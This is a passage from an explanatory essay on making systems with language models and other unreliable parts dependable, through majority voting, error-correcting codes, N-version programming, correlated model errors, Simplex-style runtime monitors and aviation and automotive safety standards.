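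A licence, a training record and years of supervised work also give an employer some evidence of a person's reliability. They are useful because people who pass an examination tend to have other abilities that it did not test. The same inference is riskier for a model, which may have an unusual mixture of strengths and weaknesses. A pilot also has strong reasons to be careful, such as the risk of losing a licence or dying in a crash. These risks do not apply to a model, so the company that uses it has to bear the responsibility.

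The most important difference may be how quickly a model can be copied. Suppose 14 plants have separate crews, each with an independent 50 percent chance of mishandling a certain emergency. The chance that all 14 would mishandle it is about one in 16,000. If all 14 instead used the same model, and there were a 50 percent chance that it had a flaw that always made it mishandle that emergency, the average failure rate would be the same, but the chance that all 14 plants would fail would be 50 percent. Real crews are not fully independent, since they share training and procedures, but at Halden half the crews still found the damaged steam generator when the others did not.

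Copying also has an advantage, because a developer who corrects the flaw can send the correction to every plant, while a lesson from one crew's mistake may take years to reach the others. But until somebody finds the flaw, a second copy of the model is a poor check on the first. Yang and Park's method of counting how often two failures occur together could help measure this dependence between copies, and researchers can run far more trials with a model than Yang and Park did with students.

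Bainbridge's warning also applies to companies that use AI. If the airline lets a model settle all the easy refund requests, its clerks will see only unusual requests and angry customers, and new clerks will have fewer ordinary cases to learn from. If it asks them to approve the model's decisions instead, they will be monitoring a system that is nearly always right, which Bainbridge thought people did badly. The airline would need to give its clerks regular practice at deciding cases themselves, including easy ones the model could have handled.

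## Building reliable systems from unreliable components

Every deterministic program runs on hardware that sometimes makes errors. Radiation can flip a bit in memory, and a manufacturing defect can make a circuit add incorrectly. Programmers can usually ignore these errors because engineers have built error correction into the machine. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) write that error correction makes it possible to "pretend" that ordinary computing is deterministic, and they apply error correction to a language model as well.

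### Error correction in memory and arithmetic

Suppose a memory chip stores four bits, arranged in a square with 1 0 in the top row and 1 1 in the bottom row. It also stores a check bit for each row and column, which is 1 if the row or column contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. If radiation flips the bottom-left bit, the bottom row and the left column no longer match their check bits. The error must be where they cross, so the chip can flip that bit back. Server memory uses a code that needs proportionally fewer check bits, typically 8 for every 64 bits of data, and that corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two.

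These codes protect stored numbers but not calculations. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes what happens when a stray particle strikes the circuits that multiply and add inside Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI. One bit of a sum flips before the sum reaches memory, and the memory's error correction then preserves the wrong number.

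Silent data corruption occurs when a computer produces a wrong result without any error message. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) cites reports from Meta, Google and Alibaba confirming that it still happens in their data centres despite extensive testing. In 2021 Meta's engineers described a processor that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. Decompression software used this calculation to work out file sizes, so some files disappeared. Repeating a calculation on the same defective circuit can give the same wrong answer, as it did on the faulty Pentium.

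Such errors are also hard to spot by looking at the results. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than three million hours of simulations of a data-centre chip with wires stuck permanently at 0 or 1. Only about 1 percent of the corrupted results were infinities or "not a number", the values most likely to attract attention. Fewer than 40 percent of the bit-flip errors changed just one bit, so a defence that assumes single flips isn't designed for most of them.

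One remedy is to add a check to the calculation itself. Language models spend most of their time multiplying tables of numbers. To check such a multiplication, the software can add up each column of the first table, multiply the resulting row of totals by the second table, and compare the answer with the column totals of the product. For example:

| First table | Second table | Product |
|---|---|---|
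| 1 2 | 5 6 | 19 22 |
| 3 4 | 7 8 | 43 50 |

The first table's columns add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these totals by the second table gives 62 and 72, which are also the column totals of the product. If a fault had turned 43 into 59, the product's first column would add up to 78 instead of 62, revealing the fault. For large tables, this check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

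Defenders of determinism can fairly reply that chips very rarely make mistakes, whereas a language model may be wrong on one request in 100. Methods designed for parts that fail often are therefore a more useful comparison.

### Von Neumann's majority vote

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) considered how to build a dependable machine from parts that each fail at random. He presented this work in lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952 and published it in 1956, when computers still ran on vacuum tubes.

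His basic method is to give the same input to three copies of a machine and take the majority answer. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability *p*, the failures are independent, and the answer is yes or no. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three are, which has probability *p*³. The total is

3*p*² − 2*p*³

| Each copy is wrong | The majority is wrong |
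|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% |

Voting helps a great deal when the copies are already good, and makes things worse when they are wrong more than half the time.

The vote counter can also fail. If it reports the wrong majority once in 1,000 times, and each copy is wrong 1 percent of the time, the system is wrong about 0.13 percent of the time, mostly because of the vote counter. Von Neumann noted that a machine whose answer comes from a single part can never be more reliable than that part. He also found that in a long calculation with a vote at every stage, the vote counters have to fail less than one time in six, or errors build up until the result is no better than a coin toss.

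Tripling the machinery at every stage also requires far too many parts. A calculation with 160 stages would need about 3¹⁶⁰, or 2 × 10⁷⁶, which von Neumann compared with the number of electrons in the universe. He therefore proposed replacing each wire with a bundle of thousands. A bundle means yes if at least 93 percent of its wires carry a signal, and no if at most 7 percent do. After each operation, the machine reduces errors in the bundle by taking majority votes among groups of three wires. If 90 percent of the wires were right before the vote, about 97 percent will be right afterwards.

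Von Neumann's example was a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each switching 200,000 times a second and failing one time in 200. Without correction, it would make 2.5 million errors a second. With 14,000 wires in each bundle, it would make one error every eight hours. Adding 25 percent more wires would make it about 1,600 times as reliable. He considered the design impractical with the technology of the day, but his example showed that a machine can be far more reliable than any of its parts.

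The result depends on errors being independent, and the machine has to maintain that independence. Wires that branch from the same source carry the same errors, so von Neumann shuffled each bundle before the next vote. Without shuffling, errors could reinforce one another. He also admitted that it was "unrealistic" to assume that every part always fails with the same probability, whatever its inputs and history.

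### Repeating a randomised test

Some programs use randomness on purpose. Encryption software often needs prime numbers hundreds of digits long, and it usually finds them by generating random numbers of that length and checking each with the Miller–Rabin test.

To test an odd number *n*, the program subtracts 1, then halves the result *s* times until it reaches an odd number *d*, so that *n* − 1 = 2ˢ*d*. It then picks a random base *a* from 2 to *n* − 2, raises it to the power *d*, and squares the result up to *s* − 1 times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n* at each step. If *n* is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is *n* − 1. If neither happens, *n* is certainly not prime.

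When *n* = 25, for example, *n* − 1 = 24 = 2³ × 3. With base 2, the remainders of 2³, 2⁶ and 2¹² are 8, 14 and 21, which proves that 25 is not prime. With base 7, the first two remainders are 18 and 24, so 25 passes the test. Only two of the 22 possible bases, 7 and 18, give this wrong result.

Mathematicians have proved that a composite number (one that isn't prime) passes the test for at most a quarter of its possible bases. The chance that it passes *k* rounds with independently chosen bases is therefore at most (1/4)ᵏ, which is less than one in a million after ten rounds and about one in 10²⁴ after 40. Long before 40 rounds, a hardware fault becomes more likely than the test's own error to cause a wrong answer.

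If a program always used the same list of bases, the Miller–Rabin primality test would be deterministic, but an attacker could use known methods to construct a composite number that passes for every base on the list and fools the program every time. With fresh random bases, a composite number has at most a one-in-four chance of passing each round. A deterministic test that is always correct has existed since 2002, but it is slower, and most software still uses Miller–Rabin.

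The Miller–Rabin primality test is a clear counterexample to the claim that a component must be deterministic to be reliable. Each randomized round has at most a one in four chance of wrongly passing any given composite number, so repeating the test makes an error very unlikely. Language models lack this guarantee. A model may be right on most requests but wrong nearly every time on a few, and repetition cannot fix those errors.

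### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues, most of them at the technology company Cognizant, reported that a system called MAKER had used a language model to complete more than a million steps without an error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

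When asked for the whole solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, leading models had coped with five or six disks but failed almost completely with more, as one would expect if errors accumulate. A model that gets 99 percent of moves right will typically make a mistake within the first 100, and its chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right for 20 disks is about one in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷.

MAKER uses a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contains the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt. No call has to process a long history of earlier moves, and the system can correct an error before it affects anything else.

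To correct errors, the system requests the same move repeatedly until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. If *k* is 3, an answer needs three votes when no other answer has any, and four when another answer has one.

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes agree on the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. A vote might end with the right answer ahead by, say, 5 to 2. Swapping right and wrong in that sequence gives another that ends 5 to 2 the other way. When *k* is 3, the first has probability *p*⁵(1 − *p*)² and its mirror image has probability *p*²(1 − *p*)⁵. Their ratio is *p*³ to (1 − *p*)³, and it is the same for every such pair. In general, the right answer therefore wins with probability

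*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

At *p* = 0.99, a small increase in *k* makes an enormous difference:

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Increasing the lead from 3 to 4 raises the average number of votes per move only from about 3.1 to 4.1. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

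Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, with a lead of 3. By the formula, this gives at least a 95 percent chance of an error-free run if the model gets fewer than about 0.36 percent of moves wrong. They also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format. They had noticed that such answers were wrong more often, and that discarding them left fewer moves on which several votes were wrong together.

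Voting helps only if the model's answers vary. On a fully repeatable server at temperature zero, every vote on a move would be the same, so extra votes would add nothing. Meyerson and colleagues took the first vote at temperature zero, to get the model's best guess, and the rest at 0.1.

### The assumptions behind MAKER

The right answer has to be more likely than any wrong one. If the model gives the right move 40 percent of the time and a particular wrong one 60 percent of the time, requiring a lead of 4 votes reduces the chance of getting the right move to 16 percent. If the model favored a wrong answer like this on even one of the million moves, the run would probably fail.

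Someone also has to know how to divide the task into small steps. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves instead of one, only about one call in 23,000 would get them all right at *p* = 0.99, so the system would need a vast number of calls before correct answers could outvote the rest. The puzzle divides naturally into moves, but the steps in settling a customer's complaint are much harder to identify. In early experiments, Meyerson and colleagues had models divide up long multiplications themselves, with promising results.

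The formula also assumes that the votes are independent. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model got no move wrong in both of two runs. In the full puzzle, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence would predict, especially when the software tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. One move took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that a wording that happens to cause errors does not affect every vote.

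The obvious objection is that a short program can solve the puzzle perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues agree, but say they chose the puzzle to test whether a model can carry out a very long series of instructions, not because anyone needs the solution. That is reasonable for an experiment, and MAKER's success refutes the idea that a component that errs once in a few hundred uses cannot complete a million steps. But the prompt already contained the strategy, so the result is little evidence about tasks for which nobody can write down the rules.

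Discarding suspicious answers helps because a missing answer is easier to recover from than a wrong one. The same is true of bits in computer memory. A row's check bit is enough to fill in one missing bit, but if a bit is wrong, the check bit shows only that the row contains an error. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) uses the mathematics of error-correcting codes to predict when a group of agents can complete a task although some of them fail to answer. For example, if a check shows that two steps of a proof do not fit together, and another agent has confirmed one of them, the fault must be in the other. The theory assumes that every answer an agent gives is correct. It leaves out the harder cases for language models, in which agents are confidently wrong or fail together.

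### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers tried something like von Neumann's method in the 1970s. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes the majority answer. Copies of a single deterministic program would not help because they all contain the same faults. Supporters hoped that programs written separately would fail independently.

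Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence system. Each program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor, using 15 conditions such as whether certain points fit inside a circle. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to qualify. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

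Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests, including six that never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests, but this happened on 1,255. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Programmers who had never spoken to one another made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be either 0 or 180 degrees. About half of all the faults appeared in more than one program. A fault shared by programs from the two universities couldn't have come from a particular teacher, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. Programmers probably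 made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were harder than others.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result applied to one small program and showed only that N-version programming may work less well than it would if the versions failed independently, not that it never works. Some supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers complained that these critics had misdescribed it.

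Engineers cannot establish by testing that two very reliable programs fail independently. If each fails once in 100,000 uses, independence implies that they fail together once in ten billion, and checking this would take tens of billions of tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability levels aircraft need.

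Comparing the outputs of two programs can still detect errors. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed. They also mention the Airbus A310, where a disagreement disconnected the wing-flap controls so that the pilots could use a backup procedure. These designs need a safe way to stop, and they miss errors when both programs give the same wrong answer, which always happens if both are wrong and the answer can only be yes or no.

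### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Writing 27 programs by hand was expensive, but a company can now ask coding agents for as many as it likes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification, using 69 combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 qualifying tests.

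| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Most failures by one program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more should fail, if independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Tests on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' programs failed together less often than the students', but still nearly four times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Using a different company's model or another programming language did not reliably reduce these shared failures. Many pairs of programs written in different languages failed on exactly the same tests.

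Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification required each program to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 can contain all three. These programs would therefore give the wrong answer for a circle of radius 6.

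Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority vote in each. A single program failed on 387 tests on average, and a group of three failed on 131. The researchers regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful with coding agents.

The averages overstate the benefit of voting for most programs. One program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all failures, and without it the average for a single program falls to 173. Voting works well against one unusually bad program but much less well against mistakes that many programs share. No group failed on more than 419 tests. The groups' average of 131 failures is what one would expect if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests, because 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups would contain at least two of those programs.

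Voting still has some value for a company that can't tell which programs are good. A randomly chosen program had a 56 percent chance of never failing, compared with 68 percent for a randomly chosen group of three. But more testing might identify one of the 27 programs that never failed, and the company could then use it alone.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026), found similar results. The researchers had 12 models write programs for 224 competition problems in five languages, then discarded programs that failed a basic check. Averaged over the problems and combinations they sampled, 88 percent of the remaining programs were fully correct. Majority votes among three programs raised this to 90 percent, and votes among five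 to 91 percent.

They also calculated how much voting would have helped if the failures had been independent. Groups of three programs achieved 43 percent of that improvement, and groups of five achieved 44 percent. When the same model wrote every program in a group, the figures fell to 27 and 24 percent. Mixing models helped much more than mixing languages, and changing the prompt style made hardly any difference. Even the best pair of models, at 97 percent, did not beat the best single model, at 98 percent.

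The researchers read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that those failing in different ways could share the same underlying mistake. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on the overall dimensions of a grid and ignored how its contents were arranged.

Models share mistakes outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if each had picked a wrong answer at random. In a separate comparison of 349 models on questions with up to ten answers, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when the models came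 from different companies.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite, that stronger models tended to fail in more distinctive ways. The results may conflict because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and checked whether they gave the same wrong answer. Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed the same tests more often than chance would predict. Some of the agreement among accurate models may also come from questions with a wrong official answer, which two good models would both answer correctly and both be marked wrong for. Neither study found that different models fail independently.

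Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of the same applicants for interview. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews, but with the models about 20 percent got none. Shared mistakes also tend to make a model overrate weaker models when it marks their answers, because it accepts the errors it would make itself. A company that wants one model to check another should measure how often the two fail together on the company's own tasks.

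### Ariane 5 and Gray's transient faults

A backup that always behaves identically to the main unit can't protect against a fault they share. On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical units for measuring its position and movement, one of them a backup. Both ran software from the earlier Ariane 4, which converted a number related to the rocket's sideways speed into a format that couldn't hold numbers above 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed faster than Ariane 4 had, so the number was too large and the conversion failed. The backup unit shut down, and the main unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

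The official inquiry found that the designers had prepared only for random hardware failures. If a part breaks by chance, it makes sense to shut down its unit and switch to an identical one. Randomness alone would not have saved the rocket, because the number would have been too large every time the software converted it. A backup with a different program might have saved it, for example by using 32,767 instead of shutting down.

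Many software faults, unlike the one on Ariane 5, do not stop a backup running the same software. In 1985 Jim Gray studied why computers made by his employer, Tandem, stopped working. Tandem sold machines for uses such as banking, where interruptions are costly, and ran important programs in pairs. The main program regularly sent its current state to a backup copy on another processor, which took over if the main one failed. Gray reported that of 132 software faults in one error log, only one also stopped the backup.

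Gray called faults that recur on every attempt "Bohrbugs", after Niels Bohr's orderly model of the atom. He called faults that vanish on a second attempt "Heisenbugs", after Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. A Heisenbug might occur only when two messages arrive in an unusual order while the memory is nearly full. When the backup takes over, the messages arrive in a different order and the program works. Gray argued that most faults left in well-tested software are Heisenbugs, since testers find the Bohrbugs first.

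A retry must not repeat work that the first attempt already finished. If a program fails after taking money from one account but before adding it to another, starting again would take the money twice. Gray therefore recommended combining backups with transactions, which undo all the effects of an unfinished operation before the retry.

The same approach suits some failures of language models. If a model's reply is cut off or arrives in an unusable format, the software can discard it and ask again, as MAKER did. But Tandem's backups took over because the main program had visibly stopped, while a well-formatted reply that wrongly denies a refund has no obvious sign of failure.

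## Machine learning in safety-certified machines

A backup can take over before a failure if a simple program can detect that something dangerous is about to happen. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting such a program, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), to its F-16 fighters. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the ground. If the aircraft is about to hit a hillside, for example because the pilot has passed out in a hard turn, the program takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Otherwise it does not interfere with the pilot, who is a probabilistic component.

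Engineers use much the same arrangement when the component they cannot fully predict is a controller that learned its behaviour from examples.

### The Simplex architecture

In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex, which pairs a complex controller with a simple backup. The complex controller performs well, but nobody can fully verify it. Engineers have verified the backup, and a monitor switches control between the two.

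*Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for self-driving cars, describes the two regions that a Simplex designer has to define. The safe region contains the states in which nothing forbidden, such as a collision, has happened. The recovery region is the smaller set of states within it from which the backup can always keep the machine safe. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and 5 metres from a wall is in the safe region because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the recovery region because no brakes could stop it in time.

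The system then repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as holding the present speed.
2. The monitor calculates where that action could take the car before the next check.
3. If the car would still be in the recovery region, the monitor allows the action.
4. Otherwise, the monitor hands control to the backup, which brakes.

The car starts in the recovery region. At each check, either the proposed action keeps it there or the backup takes over while it is still there, so the car never reaches a state from which the backup cannot save it. This holds however the complex controller chooses its actions, whether it is a neural network, a person or a program that picks actions at random.

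### Braking for an obstacle

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The backup can brake at 5 m/s², but only after a delay of 0.5 seconds, during which the car holds its speed. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the braking, the car needs

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

The monitor must therefore act before the gap falls below 50 metres. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that the monitor has to allow for everything that could go wrong before its next update. If it checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to act whenever it finds a gap of less than 52 metres.

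The calculation holds only if the figures for the car are accurate. On a wet road that allowed braking of just 3 m/s², the car would need about 77 metres to stop. A monitor that still triggered braking only at 50 metres would let the car hit the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s, or 45 km/h, even if every program in the car were deterministic.

The monitor doesn't need to be deterministic either, as long as it never switches too late. On a dry road, one that switched at a randomly chosen gap between 55 and 60 metres would be just as safe, though it would annoy passengers and be harder to test.

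### Backups that nobody has verified

In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently once it has taken over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues let the complex controller, a neural network, take control back when it is safe to do so. Their system also retrains the network while the machine is running, so that the backup should have to take over less often. They tried this on a small ground vehicle crossing a field of obstacles and on a controller for an artificial pancreas.

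Verifying the backup can be difficult too, because some of the best candidates are neural networks. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks while the machine runs. In the braking example, the system could store a plan that would stop the car safely from its present position. Before allowing the next action, it would get a new plan from the backup that starts where the action ends. If the new plan also stops the car in time, the system allows the action and stores the new plan. If not, it carries out the old plan, which it has already checked.

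Mehmood and colleagues proved that this design is safe. They used neural networks to keep groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. As with translation validation for compilers, the checker is the part that must be trusted.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey of these methods, notes that engineers disagree about where to focus their effort. Some want to verify the backup and the monitor thoroughly so that regulators can accept a complex controller that would not qualify on its own. Others assume nothing about the backup and rely on returning to the latest safe plan. Both approaches can provide formal guarantees.

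An overly cautious guarantee can make the machine less useful. If engineers can prove only that the backup stops the car within 70 metres, although it needs just 50, the monitor will keep interrupting the complex controller 20 metres earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a mobile robot. The robot has several backup controllers, and its system calculates the region in which it can rely on them in its current circumstances. This gives the complex controller more freedom. The robot stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults, and when it used a complex controller that had learned by imitation.

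*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) extends Simplex to controllers built around large general-purpose models. It argues that these controllers should not have unlimited authority because they rely on "stochastic perception, learned abstractions, and open-world assumptions". Only the first reason concerns randomness. A model that always gave the same output for the same input would need a monitor just as much if it had learned the wrong abstraction.

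### When a wrapper can give a guarantee

Code around an unpredictable component can guarantee that a particular outcome never happens if engineers can define that outcome precisely and the monitor can predict it early enough for the backup to prevent it. Auto GCAS meets these conditions unusually well because hitting the ground is easy to define, the terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and the aircraft can usually climb away.

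Other outcomes are harder to define. A program can test whether a car is about to touch a wall, but nobody has written a precise definition of driving that confuses or frightens a cyclist. Engineers can substitute a measurable outcome, such as passing within 1.5 metres of the cyclist, and guarantee that the car avoids it, but a car passing at 1.6 metres may still frighten the cyclist.

The backup can also fail if a hazard appears too late for the car to stop. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 30 metres ahead of the car in the braking example, the car will travel 10 metres before the brakes respond and hit the pedestrian at about 14 m/s. The monitor makes the collision slower but does not prevent it. To restore the guarantee, the designer could limit the car to 15 m/s wherever somebody might appear 30 metres ahead, although this would slow the journey past every parked van. At that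 speed, the car can stop in 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres.

The guarantee covers only the outcome that the engineers chose. If that outcome is that the car never hits anything, the car can meet the guarantee without being useful. When the complex controller performs badly, the monitor may stop the car so often that it is almost as useless as a parked one.

### When the monitor's own view is learned

The braking calculation assumes the gap is known, but on a real road the car has to measure it. The car often uses a neural network to find objects in camera images or in readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. If the measurement is wrong, the car can reach the wrong conclusion even when the logic that compares the gap with 50 metres is perfect.

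A safety margin can compensate for a small error in the distance. If the network overestimates by up to 10 percent, it may report 50 metres when the real gap is 45.5, and the car would then hit the obstacle at about 6.7 m/s. The designer can prevent this by having the monitor act at a measured gap of 55 metres. But no margin helps if the network doesn't detect the obstacle at all, because the monitor then has no gap to compare.

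Repeated observation helps with some of these misses. If the network overlooked an obstacle in 10 percent of camera frames at random, it would miss it in five consecutive frames only once in 100,000 times, and at ten frames a second the car would travel 10 metres in that time. But a network trained without images of overturned lorries might miss one in every frame, and making the network repeatable would not make this systematic failure less likely.

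The monitor may also miss the same obstacles as the controller, especially if both use the same camera and network. It is then a much weaker check than one would expect from its miss rate alone. The proof about the recovery region remains valid, but the collision rate depends mostly on how often a learned component fails, which engineers have to estimate by testing.

Perception errors can undermine a car's ability to stop. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 100 metres away. But the software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and discarded its record of her previous movements each time. It therefore failed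 to predict that she would cross the car's path.

The car was a Volvo with its own automatic braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving. Volvo's later simulations suggested it would have prevented the collision in most cases. Uber instead relied on a human operator to intervene, who was looking at a phone. An independent braking system would have needed only to detect Herzberg as an obstacle, without classifying her.

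*Certified Control* proposes a way to keep the monitor simple without giving it less information about the road. The complex controller must supply evidence that its next action is safe, and the monitor checks that evidence. For example, the controller could select the lidar readings that show where the car ahead is, and the monitor could check that the readings are consistent and show enough room to stop. Checking the evidence is usually much easier than finding it. The designers still have to trust the sensors and show that the checks would reject misleading evidence.

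### What conventional safety standards require

Manufacturers of cars, aircraft and industrial machinery have to satisfy standards that engineers wrote mainly for conventional software. The main US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulation on airliner systems, section 25.1309, requires equipment to perform as intended and catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable. It does not mention determinism, though people often say that the aviation rules require software to be deterministic. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this requirement to the FAA, but they cite a 2010 document from SAE International, an engineering society. The document appears to be ARP4754A, an industry guideline that the FAA accepts as one way to comply with its regulations.

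DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software. Developers must write down what the software should do, trace the code to those requirements, test it against expected results and show that the tests exercised its structure thoroughly. They must also analyse the longest time it could take to run. The objectives strongly favour software that always gives the same output for the same input, because a test with one expected result is easy to write and to repeat for an inspector. But no objective requires this behaviour as a general rule.

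The previous edition, DO-178B, did have an explicit rule about determinism. Tools, such as programs that generate or check flight software, could qualify only if they were deterministic. In a 2003 order, the FAA warned against interpreting this too strictly. If a tool's output varied but every variation was correct, the FAA would treat the tool as deterministic. Even the imaginary compiler that picks registers at random could then count as deterministic, if someone could show that every program it produced was correct.

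Outside aviation, requirements for determinism often concern timing. Rabanser and colleagues cite a requirement in nuclear power that computers respond within set times. IEC 61508 recommends designs with a guaranteed maximum response time, and recommends them more strongly as the consequences of failure get worse. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, requires developers to estimate an upper limit on running time and to stop one program from delaying or corrupting another.

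These standards sometimes use the word "deterministic" about failures. ISO 26262's definition of a systematic failure, part of which Khlaaf quotes, describes a failure related "in a deterministic way" to a cause that only a change such as a redesign can remove. This definition does not require developers to make software's outputs repeatable.

In a table of design techniques, IEC 61508 also marks artificial intelligence for correcting faults as "not recommended" at all but the lowest of the standard's four safety levels. The entry covers only that use of AI, and a developer can justify a technique with this mark to an assessor, so it is not the ban on AI that people sometimes take it for. Still, the standard contains little that would help someone justify a neural network.

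### Standards and laws for machine learning

Conventional standards fit machine learning badly because engineers cannot trace any single number inside a neural network to a requirement. A network that detects pedestrians may contain millions of these numbers, and no one number explains why it recognises a child in a raincoat. Once trained, a network can give the same answer for the same image every time, but its developers still can't work out its behaviour from the requirements. EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, says instead that AI systems have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is misleading for many of the systems it has in mind.

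EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes the difficulty more accurately in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It says that a model's "stochastic origin" and complexity limit how well people can understand its behaviour. The randomness here comes from how the model was developed, for example from which examples its developers happened to collect. The paper is preliminary guidance. It covers models that stop learning before approval, so EASA expects their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to stay fixed during operation.

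Approval then depends heavily on the data. An earlier study by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean proposed turning the traditional V-shaped development process into a W. In the V, developers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. In the W, they also prepare the data, train the model and verify it. They then convert the model into the form that will run on the aircraft and verify it again, because conversion or different hardware can change its outputs.

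In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within a stated range of conditions. It says the amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the output. If another process fully and independently checks everything a tool produces, the tool may not need approval. EASA also says putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the human's role is realistic when things go wrong.

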